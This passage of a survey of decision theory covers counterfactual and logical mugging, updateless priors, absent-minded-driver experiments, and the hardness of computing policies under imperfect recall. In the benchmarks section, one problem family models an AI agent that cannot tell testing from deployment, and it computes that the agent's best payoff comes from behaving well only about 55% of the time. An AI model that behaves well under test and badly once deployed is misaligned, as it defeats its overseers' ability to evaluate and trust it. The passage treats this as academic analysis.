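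The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. Telling it to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely will accept. The program will then have to pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program updated on its own proof, it would refuse, and the AI would have missed a bet that the AI valued at $4,950.

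The argument is sound as advice about what to build, but it leaves open the old dispute about binding, which is whether a free agent should also pay after seeing the proof. Someone in the discussion similarly suggested that fixed probabilities for mathematical statements are very likely right for deciding which AI to write, but that it is much harder to say which decision theory to follow oneself.

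Another participant argued that the agent shouldn't pay, because a calculation is a different kind of discovery from a coin toss. UDT starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent that sees tails learns only which of them it is in. An agent that calculates a digit of pi can learn what those worlds are like, or whether some of them exist, so it has reason to re-evaluate its whole policy.

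Someone else doubted that we can separate empirical and mathematical uncertainty so neatly. If a safe opens only when you solve a mathematical problem, being unsure what is in the safe feels just like being unsure of the solution. But only the contents of the safe could have been different, so the example gives more support for treating the two alike before the calculation than after it.

### How ignorant should the prior be?

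Even when the coin is not a mathematical fact, a defender of paying has to say which earlier probabilities count. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong user MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn, which has no natural probability like the coin's 1/2. Omega may give the agent 1,000 units of value if the marble is red, and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. The agent has spent years looking for evidence of the colour, and its probability for red has gone up and down. If that probability was once 0.6 and later 0.4, a policy of paying was worth 200 by the earlier figure and −200 by the later one.

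Mathematical knowledge also builds up over time, a point Wei Dai raised in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the source of Slepnev's puzzle. A machine that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If a digit of pi had been different, a machine that wants only staples would have had control, and the choice would have been between 10^10 staples and 10^20 paperclips. Before either knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whichever got control would make what the other wanted. Dai asks whether people building an AI together should settle how to share its benefits now, wait until they know more, or bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

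Slepnev and Paul Christiano tried to construct a suitable prior at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They wanted an agent that would pay in the logical mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. Slepnev describes the result in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013).

They first tried building theories one axiom at a time, rejecting only axioms that quickly led to a contradiction. This method can get stuck, because sometimes a statement and its negation both quickly lead to a contradiction. They then tried grading theories by how many consistency tests each theory passed, but this allowed a single supposition to imply both a statement and its negation.

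The version they kept gives weight to several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these is inconsistent, but the proof of that is long. The agent samples random proofs within each theory, and a proof's length affects its chance of being selected. The agent uses these proofs to estimate the payoff of each program it might run, then chooses a program rather than an act. The example below gives the two theories equal weight.

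| Program | Value in the logical mugging | Value in an even-money $100 bet on the parity |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the digit, then do what looks best | $0 | $100 |
| Pay, or bet on "even", without calculating | $4,950 | $0 |

The agent therefore pays Omega without using the digit, but calculates it before betting. Slepnev called the algorithm UDT1.5. He claimed that it solves the problem if it has a suitable prior, but he gave only a sketch and no theorem. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposes a different prior that seemed likely to work well with UDT.

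A prior can easily contain too much information. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a system that predicts a sequence by favouring continuations that short programs can generate. A short program can generate pi, but a program that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it has to be longer. A powerful system of this kind will therefore predict distant digits of pi correctly, even without being told that the sequence is pi. If it assigns a probability below 1/101 to the digit being odd, a policy of paying looks bad from the start.

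A prior can also include too little mathematics. An agent that set aside all of its mathematics would lose the arithmetic it needs to compare $10,000 with $100. Even if the agent set aside less, UDT would still need its earlier self to foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world can't list in advance everything it might calculate. Demski and Garrabrant call "logical updatelessness" an open problem because UDT relies on a complete Bayesian prior, which an agent with logical uncertainty doesn't have.

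### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes to mind

Some recent proposals allow the prior to change. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers an agent that thinks of a possibility it had missed. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old plan, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the best plan still available under that prior.

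Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. She plans to always dare, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. But the predictor dares, and she realises for the first time that it might be a crazy type that dares whatever she does.

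If she now thinks she should have given the crazy type a probability of c, always daring was worth −10c and swerving when the predictor dares was worth −1. She therefore swerves if c is above 1/10. But an ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring in order to make her think of the crazy type. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her plan.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the best plan under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that it follow the best plan.

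Their proposal could help someone who commits to paying Omega and only later thinks of No-mega, the predictor that rewards refusal. It doesn't settle the logical mugging, because the agent knew all along that the digit would be either even or odd, so calculating it doesn't bring a new possibility to mind. Macé and colleagues explicitly leave logical uncertainty aside.

### Paying for a while and then stopping

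Demski discusses the mathematical case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week, forever, because of the same digit of pi. If the digit had gone the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week it predicted the agent would pay. Under ordinary UDT, if the first payment is worthwhile, so are all the others. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000, and Demski expects that many people who were happy to pay once would feel foolish by then.

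He also imagines a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updating. An agent with this prior refuses muggings on Earth to please the lizards, and no amount of evidence that it lives on Earth will change its policy. Agents need broad priors to learn about the world, but a broad prior is likely to contain strange possibilities like this.

Demski therefore considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to the probabilities it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time increases without limit as t does. For example, in week t an agent might use only what it had learned by week t/2. If Omega reveals the digit in week 10 and asks for money every week from then on, the agent pays through week 19, for a total of $1,000, and then stops.

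The delay lets such an agent pay in a single mugging without paying forever for the same digit. But before it learned the digit, it would have valued each later week's game at $4,950 too, so it would have wanted to commit to paying every week. Demski has an imaginary critic argue from this that any updating gives an agent a reason to make itself updateless. He replies that nobody has proved a UDT agent would want to stay as it is either. He thinks one with a broad prior would probably change itself, because it could see that it has trouble learning.

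Demski doesn't firmly endorse Eventual Learning, and he leaves open whether UDT can satisfy it with any suitably rich prior. But he argues that we want some updating of the prior. Suppose we could give an AI exactly the right values but couldn't decide between two priors, one of which would lead to disaster. If the AI could work out which prior we should endorse, we would want it to do so and act on the answer, not split its confidence evenly between the two forever. Demski thinks we are in a similar position with our own priors.

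Another approach, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and someone who posts as Diffractor, treats the two results as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, each side begins with $500, Omega comes five times, and the agent maximises the product of the two final sums. The agent pays twice, which leaves $20,500 on one side and $300 on the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero. Demski admits that the example is rough. In a single mugging, the side that pays gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain.

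A commenter on his post would have an agent keep its prior about physical facts but update on logical ones. The commenter believes that their formal criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved it. On the simplest version of this view, the agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit that the agent has calculated. But Slepnev's argument still applies before the agent knows the digit. If asked at that point to write a program to meet Omega in its place, the agent would write one that pays.

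## Experiments on people and algorithms for forgetful agents

The dispute about the absent-minded driver is over what he should do at an exit. Economists have also studied what people do in his position, and computer scientists have looked for ways to calculate good policies for forgetful agents in much larger problems.

### Two people in place of one driver

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods can't make people absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version instead. Two subjects formed a team and received equal payoffs wherever the trip ended. Each controlled one exit but had to decide without knowing which exit it was or whether their teammate had already decided.

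When the experimenters kept re-pairing subjects at random, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both agents act alike, which matches the best plan the driver can make in the bar. With the original story's payoffs, each agent in that equilibrium turns off a third of the time. When the same two people stayed together, one settled on turning off and the other on driving on.

Each subject controlled only one exit, so this design can't settle what the driver controls at an exit. It does show that people can reach Gilboa's equilibrium with practice. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, also worried that a second person changes the problem. Someone who turns off risks a partner's money as well as their own, and people may like to leave others a decision to make, so they might turn off less often than a lone driver.

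### Making people forget

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual subjects forget by distracting them. They recruited 54 undergraduates at the University of Arkansas and tested them in busy places such as the student union. Every five seconds, a handheld device showed a road map with payoffs of $1 to $5 for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. Within those five seconds, the subject had to choose whether to exit or stay, and also match a letter for ten cents. Each of 15 maps came up twice, but never twice in a row. The subject's first answer for a map applied to the first exit and the second answer to the second exit, so subjects who didn't remember a map couldn't tell which exit they were deciding about.

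Subjects then took a memory test in which half the maps were new. With maps from the first and last periods excluded, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would average 7. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Subjects said they had seen 63% of the old maps and 55% of the new ones, so they remembered very little.

The table covers six of the nine maps on which the second exit paid the most. Deck and Sarangi left out the other three because subjects first saw them in the opening periods, when they could still tell that a map was new. The table's predictions are for the best plan and for Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent policy, which a driver would not want to change at an exit.

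| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Exit rate under the best plan | Exit rate under the time-consistent policy | Exited at first viewing | Exited at second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $5, $2 | 33% | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| $2, $5, $3 | 25% | 50% | 77% | 71% |
| $3, $5, $1 | 75% | 83% | 69% | 69% |
| $2, $4, $1 | 67% | 78% | 65% | 67% |
| $1, $4, $3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| $2, $5, $4 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 62% |

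The map in the top row is the original problem with a dollar added to each payoff. On this map, subjects turned off about twice as often as under the best plan and earned about $1.80 on average, less than the $2 they would have got by never turning off. Deck and Sarangi conclude that the paradox affected many of them.

The other rows make this less convincing. On five of the six maps, subjects turned off roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, although the best exit rate ranged from 0% to 75%. Deck and Sarangi were puzzled by the last map, which adds a dollar to every payoff on the map above it. With only five seconds to decide, many subjects may have aimed for the exit with the biggest payoff and guessed that they had reached it.

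The subjects weren't clicking at random, though. On three other maps where the end of the road had the highest payoff, over 40% of them stayed on the road to the end every time. Someone guessing would do that less than 2% of the time.

Finally, subjects programmed a car with one instruction, exit or stay, for both exits. On the $1, $5, $2 map, 54% of subjects programmed it to stay but had taken the first exit when driving. Levati and colleagues object that subjects could in effect randomise while driving but not while programming. Someone who followed the best randomised plan would also program the car to stay, and would take the first exit a third of the time when driving.

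### Planning and driving with the same urn

Levati and colleagues let subjects randomise at both stages. They asked 144 students in Jena to imagine an urn of 100 balls and decide how many to mark "exit" and how many "continue". The computer drew a ball at each exit. Subjects first chose one urn for each map as a plan. In the second stage, each map appeared twice, and subjects chose an urn each time. There was no time limit, but with 72 maps it was hard to remember any one. In half the sessions, the computer also randomised which urn applied to which exit, so even subjects who remembered a map couldn't tell which exit they were choosing for.

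On all ten maps where plan and act can conflict, and in all four versions of the experiment, subjects chose fewer "continue" balls on average than they had planned. Of these 40 differences, 37 were statistically significant.

Under the time-consistent policy, the probability of driving on is two-thirds of what it is under the best plan (4/9 instead of 2/3 in the original problem). When the urns applied in their natural order, subjects' probability of driving on was 69% of what they had planned, which is close to two-thirds. When the computer randomised the order, the figure was 85%, although the same reasoning applies.

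In half the sessions, subjects also guessed which exit they were at. Those who guessed the second exit turned off more often, even when the computer had randomised the order and their guess was worthless. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. This may be why people depart from their plans at an exit, but the experiment gives no reason to think they should.

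### Why the best policy is hard to compute

The original driver's best plan is easy to find because the expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has a single peak. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the expected payoff in larger problems is still a polynomial. It can include a cubed term if the agent might visit an information set three times, and each further information set adds variables.

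In one of their examples, the driver passes three identical exits. Turning off at the third pays 10, driving past all three pays 1 and every other route pays nothing. If he drives on with probability p, he expects

10p²(1 − p) + p³ = 10p² − 9p³,

which is highest at p = 20/27, or about 0.74, and is then worth about 1.83.

Conversely, any polynomial whose variables are probabilities is the expected payoff in some problem for a forgetful agent. A general method for finding the best policy could therefore also maximise any of these polynomials, which can have many peaks.

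Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One such puzzle gives a list of clauses like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether some choice of values for the letters makes every clause true. To turn this into a decision problem, suppose a clause is picked at random and the agent must give values for its three letters, one at a time. The agent sees only the current letter and forgets its earlier answers. It gets 1 if its answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise.

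The agent can't tell which clause was picked at random, so a pure policy gives each letter the same value in every clause. The agent can be sure of winning only if some set of values makes all the clauses true, so finding the best policy solves the puzzle. This agent is forgetful but never visits an information set twice, so the difficulty doesn't depend on absentmindedness.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem. If the three letters in each clause are different, the agent wins 7/8 of the time just by tossing a coin for each answer. But it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which the agent can always win from those in which it can barely beat 7/8. Tewolde and colleagues give the general result. For any margin ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a target payoff or every policy falls short of it by at least ε. (This takes payoffs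 to lie between 0 and 1.)

### Settling for a CDT equilibrium

Because the best policy can be too hard to find, researchers often look for a CDT equilibrium. This is a policy where the agent expects no gain from deviating once, at any information set, if it otherwise follows the policy. It extends action-optimality to problems with many information sets.

The agent evaluates an act at an information set by multiplying the probability of reaching each decision point in the set by the payoff expected after the act there, then adding the results. The total equals the slope of the expected payoff with respect to that act's probability. A CDT equilibrium is therefore a policy from which no small change improves the expected payoff to first order. A computer can search for one by repeatedly adjusting the policy in a direction that increases the expected payoff.

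But the search can end at a poor policy. If the driver with three exits always turns off, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. Driving past it would only take him to the second, where he would turn off and again get nothing. Always turning off is therefore a CDT equilibrium, although the best policy is worth 1.83.

An EDT equilibrium avoids this trap. At each information set, the agent chooses the best instruction for all its visits to that set together, holding its behaviour at other sets fixed. The three-exit driver has only one information set, so his EDT equilibrium is the best policy. An agent with several sets can still get stuck with a worse policy if improving it requires changing the instructions at two sets at the same time.

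*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares how hard these targets are to compute. In the table, moderate precision means computing time may grow as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. High precision means it may grow only with the number of digits required.

| Target for a single agent | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | Fast method exists | PLS-complete |
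| CDT equilibrium | Fast method exists | CLS-complete |

PLS is a class of problems that can be solved by making one improvement after another until none is left, although this may take an extremely long time. CLS is a part of PLS that includes the corresponding problems with continuous quantities, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller than PLS. If they are right, a CDT equilibrium is easier to find to high precision than an EDT equilibrium. The results that put EDT equilibria in these classes also require a fixed limit on the number of acts at each information set.

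With several players, there may be no Nash equilibrium for an algorithm to find, meaning no set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In one example from the paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If either player favoured one side, the other could exploit it, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose left and right with equal probability. But then the footballer's two choices would differ half the time, and she would do better by always choosing the same side, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

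Under the usual assumptions, deciding whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is harder than any problem in NP. The same is true of EDT equilibria. A CDT equilibrium always exists, but finding one to high precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games.

### Problems with millions of decision points

Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems from three families. The first models a developer who tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it. The tests work only if the agent can't tell a simulation from reality and doesn't remember whether it has already been tested.

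In their simplest example, the agent gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, and at most two tests. If the second test also has probability 4/5, an agent that behaves well with probability g expects

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first bracket is its probability of being deployed. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium but is worth only 2.

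The second family resembles the game Battleship. The agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it finds but must forget who was unsuitable, because that information is private. It may therefore pick the same unsuitable person again. The third family consists of randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. The other algorithms look for CDT equilibria. Gradient descent changes the policy by a small step in the direction that most improves the payoff, then adjusts it so that the probabilities still add up to one. AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step size. For each act, regret matching adds up how much better that act would have done than the current policy at each step, then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. RM+ is a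 variant that resets negative totals to zero.

| Problem family and size of tree | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 nodes | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| Simulation, 540,000 nodes | 6.41 (unfinished) | 8.54 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| Detection, 2,000 nodes | 17.50 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 17.50 |
| Detection, 18 million nodes | none | 26.38 | 26.48 | 26.71 |
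| Random, 24,000 nodes | 0.72 (unfinished) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69 (unfinished) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random, 23 million nodes | none | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These are expected payoffs, given as medians over 12 random starting policies for every algorithm except Gurobi. Most runs had a four-hour limit, but runs on a few of the largest detection problems had twelve hours.

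Gurobi finished only 17 of the 61 problems, none with more than about 100,000 nodes. On the 13,000-node simulation problem it took over four minutes, while RM+ found an equally good policy in about a second. RM+ achieved the best payoff, or tied for it, on 43 problems, AMSGrad on 37, and gradient descent on 27. But AMSGrad converged on more problems than RM+, 60 compared with 55. AMSGrad had an advantage here because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reported the best one, while RM+ has no settings to adjust.

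In the published examples where Gurobi finished, the other algorithms also found the best payoff. On the random problems, settling for a CDT equilibrium can mean a lower payoff. In one with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 1.00 when time ran out, while the median run of RM+ converged to a policy worth 0.92. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to a CDT equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

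## How the decision theories answer the cases

An agent that pays Omega after tails differs from a CDT or EDT agent in more than one way. Every decision theory has to specify whether the agent chooses a single act or a whole policy, whether it updates on its observations before comparing options, and which connections between the choice and the rest of the world matter. A choice can be evidence of something, cause something, or be the output of a calculation that something else also carries out. People often conflate the three questions because the best-known theories that recommend paying depart from CDT on all three.

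### A graph with a node for the decision rule

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use causal graphs to separate the questions. Each node stands for something that can vary, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A mechanised graph also has nodes for the rules by which things behave. The important rule here is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy if it makes only one decision. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the mugging, but it is easy to describe with a graph like theirs.

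```
decision rule ──► prediction ──► payoff
decision rule ──► act ─────────► payoff
coin ───────────► act            (the agent hears the result)
coin ───────────► payoff
```

An arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction because Omega makes its prediction by working out how the agent decides.

Under an evidential theory, the agent conditions on its choice, which means treating it as news. News can travel against the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence about the decision rule, and so about the prediction. Under a causal theory, the agent instead imagines setting the choice by hand, which cuts the arrows leading into it. Only things further along the arrows can then change. If a is the act, r the rule, o the observation and do( ) an intervention of this kind, the agent maximises one of these expected payoffs:

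```
EDT               E[U | a, o]
CDT               E[U | do(a), o]
Updateless EDT    E[U | r]
Updateless CDT    E[U | do(r)]
```

The updateless versions replace the a in the ordinary versions with r and drop o. To show what each change does, we make them separately for a causal agent in the mugging. The table gives the value of paying compared with refusing.

| The agent chooses | After updating on tails | Without updating |
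|---|---|---|
| An act | −$100 | −$50 |
| A decision rule | −$100 | $4,950 |

Paying looks good only to an agent that chooses a rule without first updating on tails. If the agent chooses an act instead, it can't affect the prediction, so it sees paying as only an even chance of losing $100. If it updates and then chooses a rule, it can affect the prediction, but the prediction makes no difference once the coin has landed tails.

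MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000, while one that leaves the $1,000 behind whenever it sees the million expects $990,010. To act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on what it sees. In the ordinary version, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing a rule is enough to make a causal agent take one box.

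The graph also shows why the prediction has to depend on the rule and not on the act. Suppose the predictor fills a transparent box if and only if the agent will take that box alone. An agent that takes it alone only when it is empty would make every prediction false. The arrows would run in a loop from the act to the prediction, to what the agent sees, and back to the act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by basing the prediction on what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Nesov's Omega likewise predicts what the agent would do on tails, even when the coin has landed heads.

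### Twins and blackmail

Neither change is enough in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

The twins observe nothing before choosing, so updating doesn't matter. A CDT agent defects because its act has no effect on its twin. Updateless CDT also defects, because physically changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin cooperates. An agent can also cooperate on logical grounds, by treating both decisions as the output of one calculation. If that output were different, both twins would act differently.

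An action can also be evidence about something that doesn't logically depend on it. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT owner who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the decision, either causally or logically. A policy of paying loses $199 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing, so an updateless EDT owner refuses.

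### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) relies on logical dependence. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he says that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its calculation everywhere that calculation takes place.

Yudkowsky's example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both are built may still not know the answer. If they learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, they can conclude that the one on Venus does too. But because they already knew the physical state of both machines, an ordinary causal graph would treat their remaining uncertainty about the two displays as independent. He therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. A TDT agent adds a similar node for its own decision and works out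 what would follow if that node were changed.

TDT still uses what the agent has observed. Yudkowsky says the agent conditions on the known starting conditions of its calculation before changing the output. He also claims that TDT succeeds in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues someone from the desert only if he predicts that they will pay him once they reach town. These claims can both hold if the agent recalculates everything that depends on its output. The rescue depends on that output, so a TDT agent in town still reasons that refusing to pay would have left it in the desert. The coin in the mugging doesn't, so the agent keeps it at tails and refuses to pay. However, Yudkowsky only summarizes the theory and lists several open problems, and he thinks Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them by not updating.

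### Updateless decision theory and the numbered copies

Dai proposed his theory in August 2009, five months after Nesov posted the mugging. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he didn't yet call it updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm's input contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. It has preferences about how certain programs run, including any program that describes a universe with the AI in it. For each possible output, it uses a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how those programs would run if it returned that output for that input. It then picks the output with the highest expected value.

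Dai represents the mugging as a short program that runs once for each result of the coin. (He has Omega ask for money on heads, but the calculation is the same.) The AI starts with $100. If it outputs "pay" for tails, it ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it outputs "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. When the AI hears that the coin landed tails, it learns which output it has to supply, but the average still includes both runs.

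Evidence can still affect what the AI does. In another of Dai's examples, it must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white, and the AI's score rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, answering 4/9 gives the best average score, and an agent that updates would give the same answer.

Dai later found a problem with this first version, now called UDT1. It arises when Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

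A UDT1 agent that receives the number 1 has to estimate what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A means copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B means copy 2 chooses B, and either choice is worth nothing. If choosing A means copy 2 chooses B, then either choice is worth $10, so the agent may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent starts by comparing complete policies.

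| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies are equally good, but the copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If both pick the policy in the third row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. They do better than the $5 they would expect if each tossed a coin.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the difference formally. Let E be a way the programs could run, U(E) its value and M the probability that the mathematical intuition gives it. On receiving an input X, a UDT1 agent picks the output Y with the highest value of

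Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

A UDT1.1 agent first picks the policy f, an assignment of outputs to all possible inputs, with the highest value of

Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns f(X). The second calculation doesn't use the agent's actual input at all, but it can be enormous. An agent with two possible acts that might receive any combination of five yes-or-no observations has 32 possible inputs and about 4.3 billion policies to compare.

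The absent-minded driver receives the same input at both exits, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree if his output can be a probability. They can differ if he randomises by drawing a number and treating it as part of his input. The best policy is then to turn off for a third of the possible numbers, and he has to choose which third. A UDT1 driver who considers only the number he has drawn, and expects to drive on for two-thirds of the others, is indifferent between turning off and driving on, just like a driver who applies action-optimality. A UDT1.1 driver chooses an action for every number at once.

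### Functional decision theory and its relatives

Functional decision theory (FDT) also has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Newcomb's predictor depends on the agent's decision function because it contains an accurate model of the agent, so an FDT agent takes one box. The agent still smokes in the smoking case because the lesion contains no such model.

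They support the distinction by asking which commitments a CDT agent would make. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, since this would make the million more likely. It would not commit to giving up smoking, because that wouldn't make cancer less likely. The two cases must therefore differ in a way that matters to the decision.

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as updateless CDT with logical arrows added to the graph. Their version is slightly simpler than the original theory, in which the agent chooses only the output for its present observation, as in UDT1. The original theory would therefore need a similar repair to handle the numbered copies.

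The logical arrows are also the least understood part of FDT. An EDT agent could learn the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents make the same decision. A CDT agent could learn its probabilities from an experiment that assigned acts at random, provided no predictor could foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the experiment would have to assign decision rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what would happen if its function had a different output. Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition.

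Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Resolute choice

Before any of these theories existed, philosophers had a simpler way to defend sticking to plans. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then follows that plan because it adopted it, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else. Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of this view.

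A resolute agent can update its beliefs as usual. It also doesn't need logical dependence, because it treats its earlier decision as a reason to act. But it must have made an earlier decision. The driver made one in the bar, while Nesov's agent hears about the game only after losing the toss.

One could extend resolute choice to plans the agent would have made. Schwarz's notion of a choosable plan, from *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, would allow this, since a plan can be choosable even if the agent never chose it. Resolute choice would then recommend paying Omega. But it would lose much of its appeal, because keeping a resolution is a familiar reason for acting, and the agent in the mugging has made no resolution.

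### The verdicts

In the table, the simulated mugging is the version in which Omega runs one copy of the agent after heads. The logical mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated.

| Theory | Driver's probability of driving on | Original mugging | Simulated mugging | Logical mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 with thirding, 0.74 with halfing | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
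| EDT | 2/3 with halfing, 0.53 with thirding | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| TDT | 2/3 if he averages over trips | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| UDT1 and UDT1.1 | 2/3 | Pay | Pay | Depends on the mathematical intuition |
| FDT | 2/3 | Pay | Pay | Unclear |
| Updateless CDT | 2/3 | Pay | Pay | Depends on the prior |
| Updateless EDT | 2/3 | Pay | Pay | Depends on the prior |
| Resolute choice | 2/3 | Pay only if already resolved to | Pay | Pay only if already resolved to |

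The CDT and EDT figures for the driver come from the earlier comparison of halfers and thirders, and depend on his rule of self-locating belief. A TDT driver treats himself as carrying out the same calculation at both exits, but Yudkowsky's summary doesn't specify whether he should average over trips or over visits to exits. Averaging over visits would give p = 0.53. Drivers who follow UDT, FDT, updateless CDT or updateless EDT choose one rule for the whole trip and so maximise 4p − 3p². For FDT and UDT1, this assumes that the output is a probability. A resolute driver does what he decided in the bar.

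In the original mugging, CDT, EDT and TDT agents all take tails as given, so they refuse to pay because paying would only cost them $100. UDT and FDT agents pay because their output for tails also determines what Omega predicts after heads. An updateless EDT agent pays because having a rule of paying is evidence that Omega would award the prize. An updateless CDT agent pays only if its rule is formed before the prediction, as in the graph above, since a later rule couldn't affect the prediction. A resolute agent pays if it had already decided to, and otherwise follows whatever theory it uses when it has no plan.

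CDT, EDT and TDT agents pay in the simulated mugging if they care about the real agent's money, because they may be the copy. The updateless agents pay for the same reason as in the original mugging. A resolute agent without a plan can fall back on CDT or EDT and pay too.

In the logical mugging, CDT, EDT and TDT agents have a proof that the digit is even, so they refuse. A UDT agent pays if its mathematical intuition still gives some weight to an odd digit, but Dai leaves open how that intuition should work. Updateless CDT and EDT agents pay if their prior predates the calculation, but refuse if that prior treats every mathematical truth as certain. An FDT agent has to suppose that both its own output and a digit of pi are different, and the theory doesn't yet provide a way to do either. A resolute agent pays if it made its resolution before calculating the digit.

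### Deciding without a belief about the exit

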